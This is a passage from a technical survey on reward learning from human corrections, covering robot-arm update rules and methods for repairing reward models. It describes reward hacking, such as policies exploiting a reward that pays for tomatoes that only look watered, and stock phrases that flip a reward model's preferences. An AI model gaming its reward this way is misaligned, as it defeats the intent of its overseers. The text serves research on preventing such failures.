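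As a remedy, Losey and colleagues propose updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. The table weight still rises by 0.4 per push, the uprightness weight stays at 3, and the robot still switches after two pushes. The rule needs features on comparable scales and assumes that people try to fix one thing at a time, though they can fix something else a moment later. It fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If lowering the arm by 0.3 tilts the mug by 0.5, the robot lowers the uprightness weight and leaves the table weight unchanged.

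The 12-person study mentioned earlier compared the two rules on a seven-joint arm that carried a cup to a table. The robot measured the length of its path, its distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In the simpler task only the robot's height above the table was wrong, while in the harder one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant did both tasks with both rules, after seeing the path they were supposed to teach and hearing how the robot would interpret their pushes.

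| Result at the end of the task | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the weights with the true ones | No significant difference | One at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup angle on the learned path | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Height on the learned path | All at once better (p < 0.001) | One at a time better (p < 0.0001) |

In the simpler task, updating one weight at a time protected the cup's angle, which the robot already had right, but did worse on its height, the only thing people had to teach. One likely reason is that the table weight didn't move at all when a downward push tilted the cup more than it lowered it. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps when there is more to correct, which they expect of most real tasks, but two tasks with three features are weak evidence. Although participants had less to undo with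 the one-at-a-time rule, they didn't feel any more successful as teachers.

### Noisy corrections

The robot can adjust every weight by an amount that depends on how uncertain its estimate of that weight is, instead of ignoring small changes. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) does this with a Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The robot stores a variance for each weight alongside its estimate, and a matrix of gains K replaces the single step size α.

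In the simplest case, where a feature rises one-for-one with its weight, the gain is

$$K = \frac{P}{P + N}$$

Here P is the variance of the robot's estimate and N is the variance of the noise in the user's corrections. If N is 0.25, the gain is 0.8 for a table weight that the robot has learned little about (P = 1) and about 0.04 for an uprightness weight that it has already learned well (P = 0.01). The push that changed the two features by 0.8 and −0.2 now adds 0.64 to the table weight and subtracts less than 0.01 from the uprightness weight.

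Each correction also shrinks the variance. After that push, the variance P for the table falls to 0.2 and the next gain is only 0.44. This makes the robot steadier but harder to correct later. Losey and O'Malley add a little variance back before every update, on the grounds that people don't know exactly what they want, and this stops the gain from falling to zero.

The robot can also use its uncertainty about the user's preferences to decide where to ask for corrections. If its path runs nowhere near a laptop, a small push reveals nothing about the laptop, so the robot should start closer to it. Once the corrections stop, the robot can use its remaining uncertainty to plan cautiously. For example, if a user pushed it away from a laptop near a table, the robot would be confident about avoiding the laptop but uncertain about the table, so a cautious plan would avoid both.

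In simulations with 48 arrangements of start position, laptop and table, the filter learned faster than the Preference Perceptron, which used the filter's average gain as its step size. The corrections all came from a simulated user and were biased, which violates the filter's assumptions, but the filter still did better.

A different way to handle noise is to ask which updates bring the weights closer to the truth at all. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, write e for the gap between the true weights and the estimate, and g for the direction of an update. The update reduces the error only if

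$$\alpha^2\|g\|^2 < 2\alpha\,(e \cdot g)$$

so it has to point roughly the right way and must not overshoot too far. If a weight is 0.5 too low, adding 0.4 helps, but adding 1.2 leaves it 0.7 too high. A user who pushes too hard can therefore make an arm swing between avoiding a pitcher and heading for it. StROL trains a small neural network in advance to adjust g, so that the condition holds for as many simulated pushes as possible. For this it needs a guess about what users are likely to want, along with a model of how imprecisely they push.

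Twelve people then taught a robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with two other methods, including one-at-a-time learning, and the learned path had lower regret. Some participants gave up on the other methods after a few pushes, which produced short correction times and high regret.

The comparison favours StROL somewhat, because its advance guess included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks, and the reported averages pool all three. When Mehta and colleagues gave StROL a wrong guess in simulation, it did no better than the plain update. They limit the network's adjustment to the size of the original update. Without a limit, the network could pull every user's learned preferences towards the expected ones and make unusual preferences impossible to teach.

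### Corrections about something the robot does not measure

None of these rules helps if the user's concern is missing from the robot's list of features. Suppose the robot measures only its distance from the table, and the user tries to turn the mug upright. The push also raises or lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that the user cares about distance from the table. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot making this mistake kept learning preferences about that distance that the user didn't have, and its path wobbled up and down.

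Their remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain each push. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. If they pushed much harder than necessary to produce the change the robot measured, they were probably trying to change something else. The confidence score is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the known features, k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on human effort. With seven joints and a λ of 1, take a push whose squared size is 10. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9, the score is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, the score is about 0.4.

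Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes, for which they knew what the person was trying to fix, to turn this score into a probability p that the known features explain the push. The update becomes

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,p\,\Delta\Phi$$

When p is 1, this is the ordinary rule. When p is 0.1, a push that would have shifted a weight by 0.4 shifts it by 0.04. When 12 people corrected a robot arm that followed a fixed path, the scores were significantly higher for pushes about features the robot knew (p-value = 0.0017).

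The score can still be misleading when features are correlated. In a related experiment with full demonstrations, 12 other people guided a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot measured distance from a laptop but not from the person. Some of the paths stayed clear of both, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A reward model with this error will look correct as long as the laptop stays in the same place.

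Even a correct low score only limits the damage, since the robot still doesn't know what the user wants. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask the user for help with the missing feature. The user gives a "feature trace" by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop outwards.

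A neural network then learns a function whose value falls along each trace. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that fits reward models to human comparisons, but compares positions along a trace instead of summaries. A trace through ten positions contains 45 ordered pairs, so a few traces can supply a lot of training data. The robot adds the learned function to its list of features and learns a weight for it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes how a robot in use detects that its features are incomplete, requests traces and then updates its reward.

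A reward model can also learn from corrections without a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train several neural networks to score the user's corrected path above slightly distorted copies of it, and do the same with full demonstrations. The user never has to identify what was missing. They report more accurate learning than earlier methods, particularly on tasks the designers hadn't anticipated. But when only one feature is missing, the traces are probably more efficient. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found that learning from them took less data and produced rewards that generalised better than learning from demonstrations without a feature list.

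### Moving the object instead of the robot

Feature traces can be ambiguous too, because dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also drags it away from anything next to the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, proposed letting the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. The motion's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so they cannot explain why it became acceptable.

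The FERRET method extends feature traces to cover these edits. In its most consistent version, the network's input is the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, along with the object's type and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". Moving a laptop 10 centimetres to the left changes its position relative to the hand in the same way as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right, so the same network can learn from either kind of correction. Two other versions infer the relations between objects from a graph of the scene.

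The main test had a cup beside a laptop, and the robot was supposed to avoid only the laptop. When the traces moved the robot, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop away but not the cup, the version based on relative positions learned something close to the true preference. The graph versions marked too wide an area, and the original feature-trace method never connected the feature to the laptop. In a scene without this ambiguity, all the models had learned the preference from robot movements, so the cup made those movements uninformative.

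In another test, the robot was meant to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, a preference that no list of positions can express. The original method learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The graph versions had close to zero error on the closed cup, for which the robot had nothing to avoid.

The evidence for FERRET so far comes from Ngui and colleagues, who developed it. They generated all the traces themselves, trained each model with five random seeds, and left a user study for later. Ordinary users might move the wrong object, or move several at once and make the correction ambiguous again. FERRET also learns only the feature, and the team has not yet used edits to estimate how much weight the feature should have.

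### Corrections that only make sense together

Users sometimes have to make one part of a robot's behaviour worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag, and it takes another push to restore the gap. A robot that learns from each push separately may conclude that the user wants the bag squeezed. Learning only from the final path avoids this, but the robot then learns nothing until the task is over, and parts of the final path may still squeeze the bag.

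Li and colleagues score the whole sequence. For any candidate weights θ, the evidence from K pushes is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta^{K-i} R(\xi_i;\theta) - c\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|a_i\|^2$$

where ξᵢ is the path after push i, R is its reward under θ, and aᵢ is the push itself. The constant c sets the cost of effort, and a δ below 1 gives less credit to earlier paths, so a temporary squeeze matters less than the result. The robot compares D with the highest value that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same weights. Weights that reward squeezing do badly in this comparison, because a user who wanted the bag squeezed would not have gone on to pull the arms apart.

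Finding the best sequence is slow, so the robot does it in advance for a sample of weights and computes only D during the task. Li and colleagues tested the method with people in an online navigation task and on a real robot. In both, the method inferred people's objectives better than methods that learned from separate pushes or from the final path alone.

### When the model of the user is wrong

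All of these methods assume something about how people push, for instance that they fix one thing at a time or use no more force than they need. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much harm a slightly wrong assumption can do. They use full demonstrations rather than pushes, but the learner relies on the same kind of choice model.

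Hong and colleagues prove a worst-case result for actions that vary continuously. For any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there could be a person who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every situation but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. If the reward has a single weight between 0 and 1, the estimate is off by more than 0.7. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded, and there is little reason to expect real people to behave like that.

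They also prove a reassuring result for people whose choices respond to rewards in an orderly way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a formal version of this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred weights. D_KL measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the situations they actually encounter. Here c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. Halving D_KL halves the bound. However, Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

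In data from ten people who played a lunar landing game, the researchers also found no sign that small errors in the learner's model of the players caused large errors in the reward it inferred. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached a landing pad off to one side. A learner that assumed near-perfect flying was wrong about where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

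Consistent bias in a user's corrections is a bigger problem for a robot arm than random clumsiness, which tends to average out over many pushes. A user who always pulls the cup towards their own body while lowering it gives the same misleading evidence each time. Good information about what people want can make up for some of this bias. In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, StROL still did better than the simpler rules when its model of how people push was inaccurate, as long as its assumptions about their preferences were right.

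## Repairing a neural reward model with new feedback

When a robot's reward model has only three weights, one push can teach it a lot, and it is easy to calculate how the new weights change the score of every other path. Neural reward models for language can have billions of weights, none of which represents anything as simple as height above a table. Developers have usually fitted these models to tens of thousands of comparisons, so one more comparison barely changes the scores, and it is hard to predict which scores will change.

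Researchers have tried adding a correction to the old reward, searching for the model's mistakes and retraining on them, and writing penalties while the policy trains. All three methods assume the true objective has stayed the same.

### Why one comparison does so little

Suppose the manager picks a short summary that her reward model scored 2.2 points below a long one. The model gave that choice a probability of only 10%. If training takes one small step on this pair alone, the score of any other response z changes by roughly

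$$\Delta r(z) \approx \eta\,(1-p)\;\nabla r(z)\cdot\left[\nabla r(\text{short}) - \nabla r(\text{long})\right]$$

where p is the 10%, η is the step size, and ∇r(z) lists how sensitive z's score is to each weight in the network.

Normally, though, the new pair is one of many, and in a dataset of 30,001 comparisons it has a weight of only 1/30,001 in the average penalty that training minimises. If fitting the new pair makes the network worse on pairs it used to rank correctly, their penalties rise and later training steps partly reverse the change. Training repeatedly on the new pair would fix that pair's ranking, but could make the network worse on other pairs by an unknown amount.

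The correction's effect on other summaries is unknown because of the product at the end of the formula. In a weighted sum, ∇r(z) is z's list of features, but in a large network the product adds up a huge number of terms that nobody can interpret. The manager's correction might spread to all long summaries, or only to those that open with the same phrase.

Small changes of wording can reverse a reward model's preference between two responses. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response to which the reward model's score was most sensitive, keeping the meaning, until the reward model switched its preference. Adding stock phrases could have the same effect. One reward model correctly preferred the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776. It switched to July 4 once the right answer included a warning that it might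 be misleading and the wrong one included a note that it was helpful and safe. The experiments use only pairs that the researchers managed to flip, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a correction to one wording may not carry over to another.

Engineers can estimate some of these effects with influence functions, which measure how much each training comparison raises or lowers the model's error on a small validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a validation set in which concise answers are preferred can expose the comparisons that led a model to favour long answers. The estimate covers only what is in the validation set, so engineers have to suspect a length bias before they can choose examples that reveal it.

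### Adding a correction to a hand-written reward

One way to limit side effects is to leave the old reward unchanged and learn only the difference between it and the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for handwritten rewards. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains a neural network g to output a correction for each transition from one state to the next. The repaired reward is the handwritten reward plus g.

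The method needs the written reward, a reference policy to compare against, and someone to judge pairs of runs. In each round it trains a policy on the current reward, collects runs from that policy and from the reference policy, and asks which run in each pair is better. It then refits g to all the answers so far by minimising

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{written}}+g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

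L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and g(τ) is the total correction along a run τ. D⁺ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks as the person does. For these pairs, the λ₁ term keeps the correction near zero on both runs. D⁻ contains the other pairs, for which the λ₂ term keeps the correction near zero only on the run the person preferred.

In one of the test environments, for example, an agent in a small grid should water all the tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes them look watered, and the written reward counts this as success. Suppose a run at the sprinkler gets a reward of 10, a reference run that waters three tomatoes gets 3, and the person prefers the reference run. To fit this preference, the correction could raise the reference run's total above 10 or lower the sprinkler run's total below 3. Raising the reference run's total, however, would encourage the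 next policy to copy that run. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the λ terms, the policy did go to the tomatoes that the reference policy had watered, and it didn't explore the rest of the grid. The λ₂ term favors lowering the sprinkler's reward instead. Both λ terms fade as the number of pairs in D⁺ grows, so the correction can eventually raise rewards too.

The other environments are more realistic simulations, each with a written reward that leads to bad behaviour.

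| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | Pays for tomatoes that only look watered | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Pays for average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR's policies did better than those of every rival method in three environments. In traffic, they matched those of a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the smaller tasks and 12,482 in the pandemic one. The totals are high because the method compares every run of one policy with every run of the other, so 79 runs of each give 6,241 pairs per round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose these numbers partly to limit how often they had to retrain a policy, so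 fewer comparisons might be enough. They generated all the answers from the true reward, with some noise, rather than collecting them from people.

The other methods' failures in the tomato grid help explain the result. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that started from scratch had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, so its policy stayed at one tomato. Another method also learned a correction, but it used the ordinary loss and drew its comparisons only from the current policy's runs. In all of those runs, the agent headed for the sprinkler. In the better ones, it watered a few tomatoes on the way, so the method kept raising the reward in that corner of the grid.

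PBRR can also get stuck. For example, suppose there are four options: the written reward ranks A first and B second, the reference policy always picks C, and D is the best. The person prefers C to A, so the correction lowers A and the policy moves to B. The person also prefers B to C, which agrees with the reward, so the correction stops changing and the policy never tries D. If B were the best option, the first comparison would have been enough to reach it. With 100 options, a method that compared random pairs would need about 50 comparisons on average to discover that A is ranked too high.

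Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a version of their method that explores further when necessary. They prove that its total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This exploration is too hard to compute in large tasks, so they turned it off in the experiments. Without exploration, they prove only that the policy will eventually be at least as good as the reference policy, given unlimited noiseless answers. New policies trained on the repaired insulin reward did well at first but got worse with much longer training, another case of overoptimisation. The repaired traffic and pandemic rewards did not have this problem.

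ITERS, an earlier method described in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), has the user mark a run and explain why it is good or bad. The system then makes extra training examples by randomising the features that the explanation leaves out, so one explained run can replace many runs. In three tasks, a handful of explained runs corrected the reward. However, the user can give only certain kinds of explanation, and here too the feedback was simulated.

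Researchers have also tried adding a correction to language reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a small add-on that adjusts a frozen model's score using features extracted from its internal activity. On harmlessness pairs where stock phrases had flipped the model's preference, the add-on restored 81.3% to 100% of the correct preferences, depending on the model. On reworded pairs, it restored only 20.5% to 65.3%. It also reversed up to 15% of the preferences that had been correct.

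### Searching for the model's own mistakes

Users can only correct mistakes they have seen. Waiting for a policy to make those mistakes can be slow, and dangerous if the policy controls a car. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes showing users imaginary behaviour instead. Its method, ReQueST, first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imaginary runs, asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrains the reward model on the labels.

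Each imaginary run τ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is how probable the run is according to the learned model of the environment, and J measures how useful the question would be. The method uses four versions of J. One looks for runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another for runs unlike any the user has labelled. A third looks for runs with the highest predicted reward, because some of them will be mistakes that a policy would otherwise exploit. The last looks for the lowest predicted reward, which gives the model more examples of danger.

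Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST, which asks for labels on imaginary runs, in a navigation task where the agent trained far from a trap but later had to start beside it. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position without the agent visiting one, and the final agent never entered the trap. When the labels were for real runs in the training area instead, the final agent failed 75% of the time. The labels came from simulated users, and the researchers designed the task so that only imaginary runs could reveal the trap.

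The constant λ sets how realistic the questions are. The navigation task needed unrealistic runs, but the most realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game. Unrealistic questions are harder for people to answer, a difficulty that tests with simulated users don't measure.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, apply a similar idea to language with a method called REFORM. It selects the 5% of a reward model's training comparisons that the model ranks correctly with the most confidence. For each, it writes a new version of the preferred response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A policy trained to give good responses supplies the five most likely next tokens, and REFORM favours the one that lowers the reward most, while aiming to keep the text fluent. This should produce a good response with a low score. REFORM also uses a policy trained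 on reversed preferences to write bad responses with high scores.

If the new version of a good response scores below the original bad one, or the new version of a bad response scores above the original good one, REFORM has found a mistake by the reward model. It adds the pair to the data with the correct label and retrains the reward model from scratch. On one of the two datasets, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790.

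Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Policies trained on the new reward models were about as harmless as before or slightly more so, but some of them wrote less varied responses.

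Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, those drops amount to three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs takes less computation, but it cut accuracy on the second dataset from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing, because the model forgot much of what it had learned.

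REFORM's weakest point is its labels, since no person checks them. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56, while a suggestion to use cat litter and crushed vitamins scored 0.73. REFORM treats this ranking as a mistake and trains the reward model to prefer the refusal. Many people would agree, but the original preferred answer suggested glitter or confetti, and some users might prefer even the cat litter suggestion to a refusal. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that developers could have people label the new pairs. They also say that the method finds examples of failure but doesn't explain them, and that it can't find every failure.

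### Penalties written during training

REFORM finishes its search before policy training starts, but the policy may still find faults that the search missed. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for faults while the policy trains. In their method, Dynalize, the reward for a response y to a prompt x at training step t is

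$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

The first term is the reward model's score. B_t is the current list of penalties, and h_j is 1 if the response shows fault j and 0 if it doesn't. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a response that scores 2 but has three faults gets 0.5 and ranks below a response with no faults that scores 1.

Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for faults in the responses that scored above average for their prompt, because training will reinforce those. It can then add one penalty to a list of penalties, written as a short description such as "asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn". A smaller model checks every new response against the list. Penalties that no longer apply to any sampled response drop off the list.

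Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks, each for 200 training steps. In the counselling task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the creative writing task, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories. The researchers used separate benchmarks to approximate the true objective, with MindEval scoring counselling from 1 to 6 and EQ-Bench scoring stories from 0 to 100.

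| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The late scores are averages over steps 150 to 200. In both tasks, the policy trained without penalties ended with a higher reward-model score and a lower benchmark score than the policy trained with them. Stopping early would easily avoid some of the decline in benchmark score, so it is fairer to compare the late scores with penalties to the best score reached without them. The late scores with penalties are still higher, by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in writing.

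The faults were often habits that would be harmless if they occurred only once. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In one counselling exchange, a client who was asked about a moment of irritation answered "Kinda took over". The policy trained without penalties generated several paragraphs and a bulleted list of exercises, while the policy trained with penalties generated a question about what that had looked like.

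Dynalize can only react to faults that have already appeared, and the "Okay" habit spread at the same rate in both runs until a penalty targeted it. The method also depends heavily on GLM 5.2, which wrote the penalties, played the client in MindEval and judged the results. Two other AI judges rescored the same counselling conversations and found late gaps of 0.46 and 0.64, similar to or larger than GLM 5.2's 0.45, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the gain. But no psychologist rated the final replies. Several penalties target reassurance or repeating the client's words back, which counsellors do on purpose. In these cases, penalties written by a language model override a reward model that psychologists helped to train.

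### Retraining on the faults it found

A list of exploited faults, with examples, seems to be what a developer needs to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. As good examples, they chose replies written during training that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. They paired each with a penalised reply to the same prompt. They then added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

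The new model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on it without penalties, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, as before. Running Dynalize with the new model found 15 faults, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20. One was ending a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." Most of the original penalties described some kind of padding, so the new pairs may have taught the model that shorter is better.

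Both lists include "stacked multi-part questions", restating the client's words before a question, and offering a menu of answers, so they overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. The retraining therefore seems to have left some known faults in place and let new ones through.

This result is strong evidence that we can't infer a limit on the remaining errors from a list of fixed ones. Test accuracy doesn't provide that limit either, because a policy tries far more replies during training than a test set contains. Suppose one reply in 10,000 has a fault that the reward model overrates. A test set of 3,000 replies has about a 74% chance of containing none. Over 200 steps of 512 replies each, the policy writes 102,400 replies, so about ten will have the fault by chance, and each high score makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

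It is less clear how far the result generalises, since it comes from one proprietary reward model, one task and a single round of retraining. The researchers also used the old model's scores to choose the good examples, so those examples could contain any fault that the old model rewarded and the list didn't mention. The new pairs involved no new human judgements, and several rounds of fresh comparisons from psychologists might have removed more of the faults.

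## What the policy keeps from the earlier reward model

Correcting a reward model doesn't change a policy that has already trained on the model's old scores. Losey and colleagues' robot arm avoids this problem by replanning after every push, but most policies trained by reinforcement learning don't replan. If the manager's reward model is updated overnight to reflect her preference for short summaries, the assistant will keep writing long ones until further training changes it.

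Training a policy on an updated reward model can be slow, because the old reward model still affects the rewards stored with past experience, the long-term value estimates computed from those rewards, and the policy's weights.

### Rewards stored with past experience

Many robot-learning systems store past moves in a replay buffer and reuse them for training. Each entry records the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The reward is the score the reward model gave when the robot made the move.

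Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method of this kind, trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q, estimates how much reward an action will bring in total, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Training the critic means reducing

$$\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\right)^2$$

where V(s′) is the critic's own estimate of what will follow from the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. An outdated r therefore affects the critic directly and the policy through it.

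Suppose a faulty reward model gave a robot a reward of 1 for carrying a cup over a laptop and 0.6 for going around it. The corrected model gives 0.2 for going over the laptop. If we ignore later rewards, the critic learns the average of the stored rewards for each route. If nine-tenths of the entries for the laptop route have the old reward, that average is 0.92, so the robot still goes over the laptop. The average would fall to 0.6 only once the robot had gone over the laptop as many times after the correction as before it.

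Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solve this by relabelling the stored experience. Their method works as follows:

1. The robot first explores for 10,000 steps without a task, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the system trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far.
3. The system runs the new reward model on every entry in the replay buffer and overwrites the stored reward.
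4. The robot acts and adds new entries, scored by the current reward model, while the actor and critic train on random samples from the buffer.
5. After a set number of steps, the teacher gives more comparisons and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Relabelling needs only computation, with no extra feedback or movement. It also makes the exploration phase more useful, since its entries originally recorded only the novelty bonus.

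To test relabelling, Lee and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Over ten runs, relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. They report learning curves for this one task, so the size of the gain on other tasks is unclear. The teacher was a program with a fixed true objective, so the experiment tests how the policy follows an improving reward model, not how it responds to a changed objective.

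Another solution is to keep no old experience. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used policy-gradient methods, which train on fresh behaviour, because they cope better with a changing reward, but they need much more experience. On three locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. A policy-gradient version with up to 2,100 comparisons didn't match the same policy-gradient algorithm trained on the true reward. Part of PEBBLE's advantage came from the exploration phase, which also helped the policy-gradient version on two of the tasks.

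Kaufmann and colleagues describe relabelling as one trick for making methods based on value estimates work with learned rewards, and trace it to work from 2018 and to PEBBLE. Researchers still use it. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, relabel every stored transition after each update to a reward model for traffic lights. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, do the same for a simulated robot arm, in a loop that runs 182 times per training run. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses PEBBLE as a baseline. A fixed dataset doesn't need repeated relabelling. In *PrefMoE* (2026), the finished reward model scores the whole dataset once, before policy training begins.

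Relabelling changes the rewards in the buffer but not the behaviour it records. If the robot never went around the laptop, the new rewards will lower the value it assigns to the old route, but the buffer will still contain no examples of the better one.

### Value estimates that outlast the correction

After relabelling, r is up to date, but V(s′) still comes from a critic trained on the old rewards. Suppose a robot earned 1 per step indefinitely under the old reward model. With γ at 0.99, the value PEBBLE uses, the critic's estimate is 100. If the corrected reward is 0.2 per step, the right estimate is 20. Even if each round of training moved every estimate all the way to its new target, the estimate after n rounds would be

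$$Q_n = 20 + 80 \times 0.99^n$$

After one round the value estimate is 99.2, and halving its error takes 69 rounds. SAC is even slower because it computes V from a delayed copy of the critic to keep training stable.

The critic's value estimates can also go wrong when the reward model's ranking hasn't changed. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) studies a system that chooses scientific experiments, where rewards shrink about 500-fold between early and late training. The order of the options stays the same, but a critic trained early overestimates later values by that factor, and large errors build up even with frequent updates. A refitted reward model could cause a milder version, since comparisons don't determine the overall level of its scores.

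*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) gives a bound on the critic's error that separates these sources of error. One term depends on the critic's starting point. A second grows with the total change in the reward raised to the power 2/3, so an eightfold larger change makes that term four times as large. A higher learning rate reduces both terms because the critic loses its old estimates faster, but it also makes the estimates fluctuate more, which increases another term.

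A more drastic option is to reset the critic. Katkuri and colleagues do this once, after an exploration phase like PEBBLE's, so that estimates based on the novelty bonus don't carry over to the real task, but they don't repeat it after later reward updates. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends periodically resetting the last few layers of an agent's networks while keeping the replay buffer, because networks tend to overfit their earliest experience. The paper doesn't study corrected rewards, but its approach fits well with relabelling because the reset critic can relearn from a buffer in which every reward is current.

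It also helps if the reward model changes no more than it needs to. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measures how much the predicted reward for the same stored moves varies from one update to the next. When feedback was scarce, the predictions of its method, REED, varied less than those of the alternatives, which partly explains why REED's policies did better.

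Some methods for training language models have no critic to correct. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) score several responses to the same prompt, compare each score with the average score, and train on newly written responses. With such methods, the old reward model's influence lies almost entirely in the policy.

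### A policy that no longer tries the alternative

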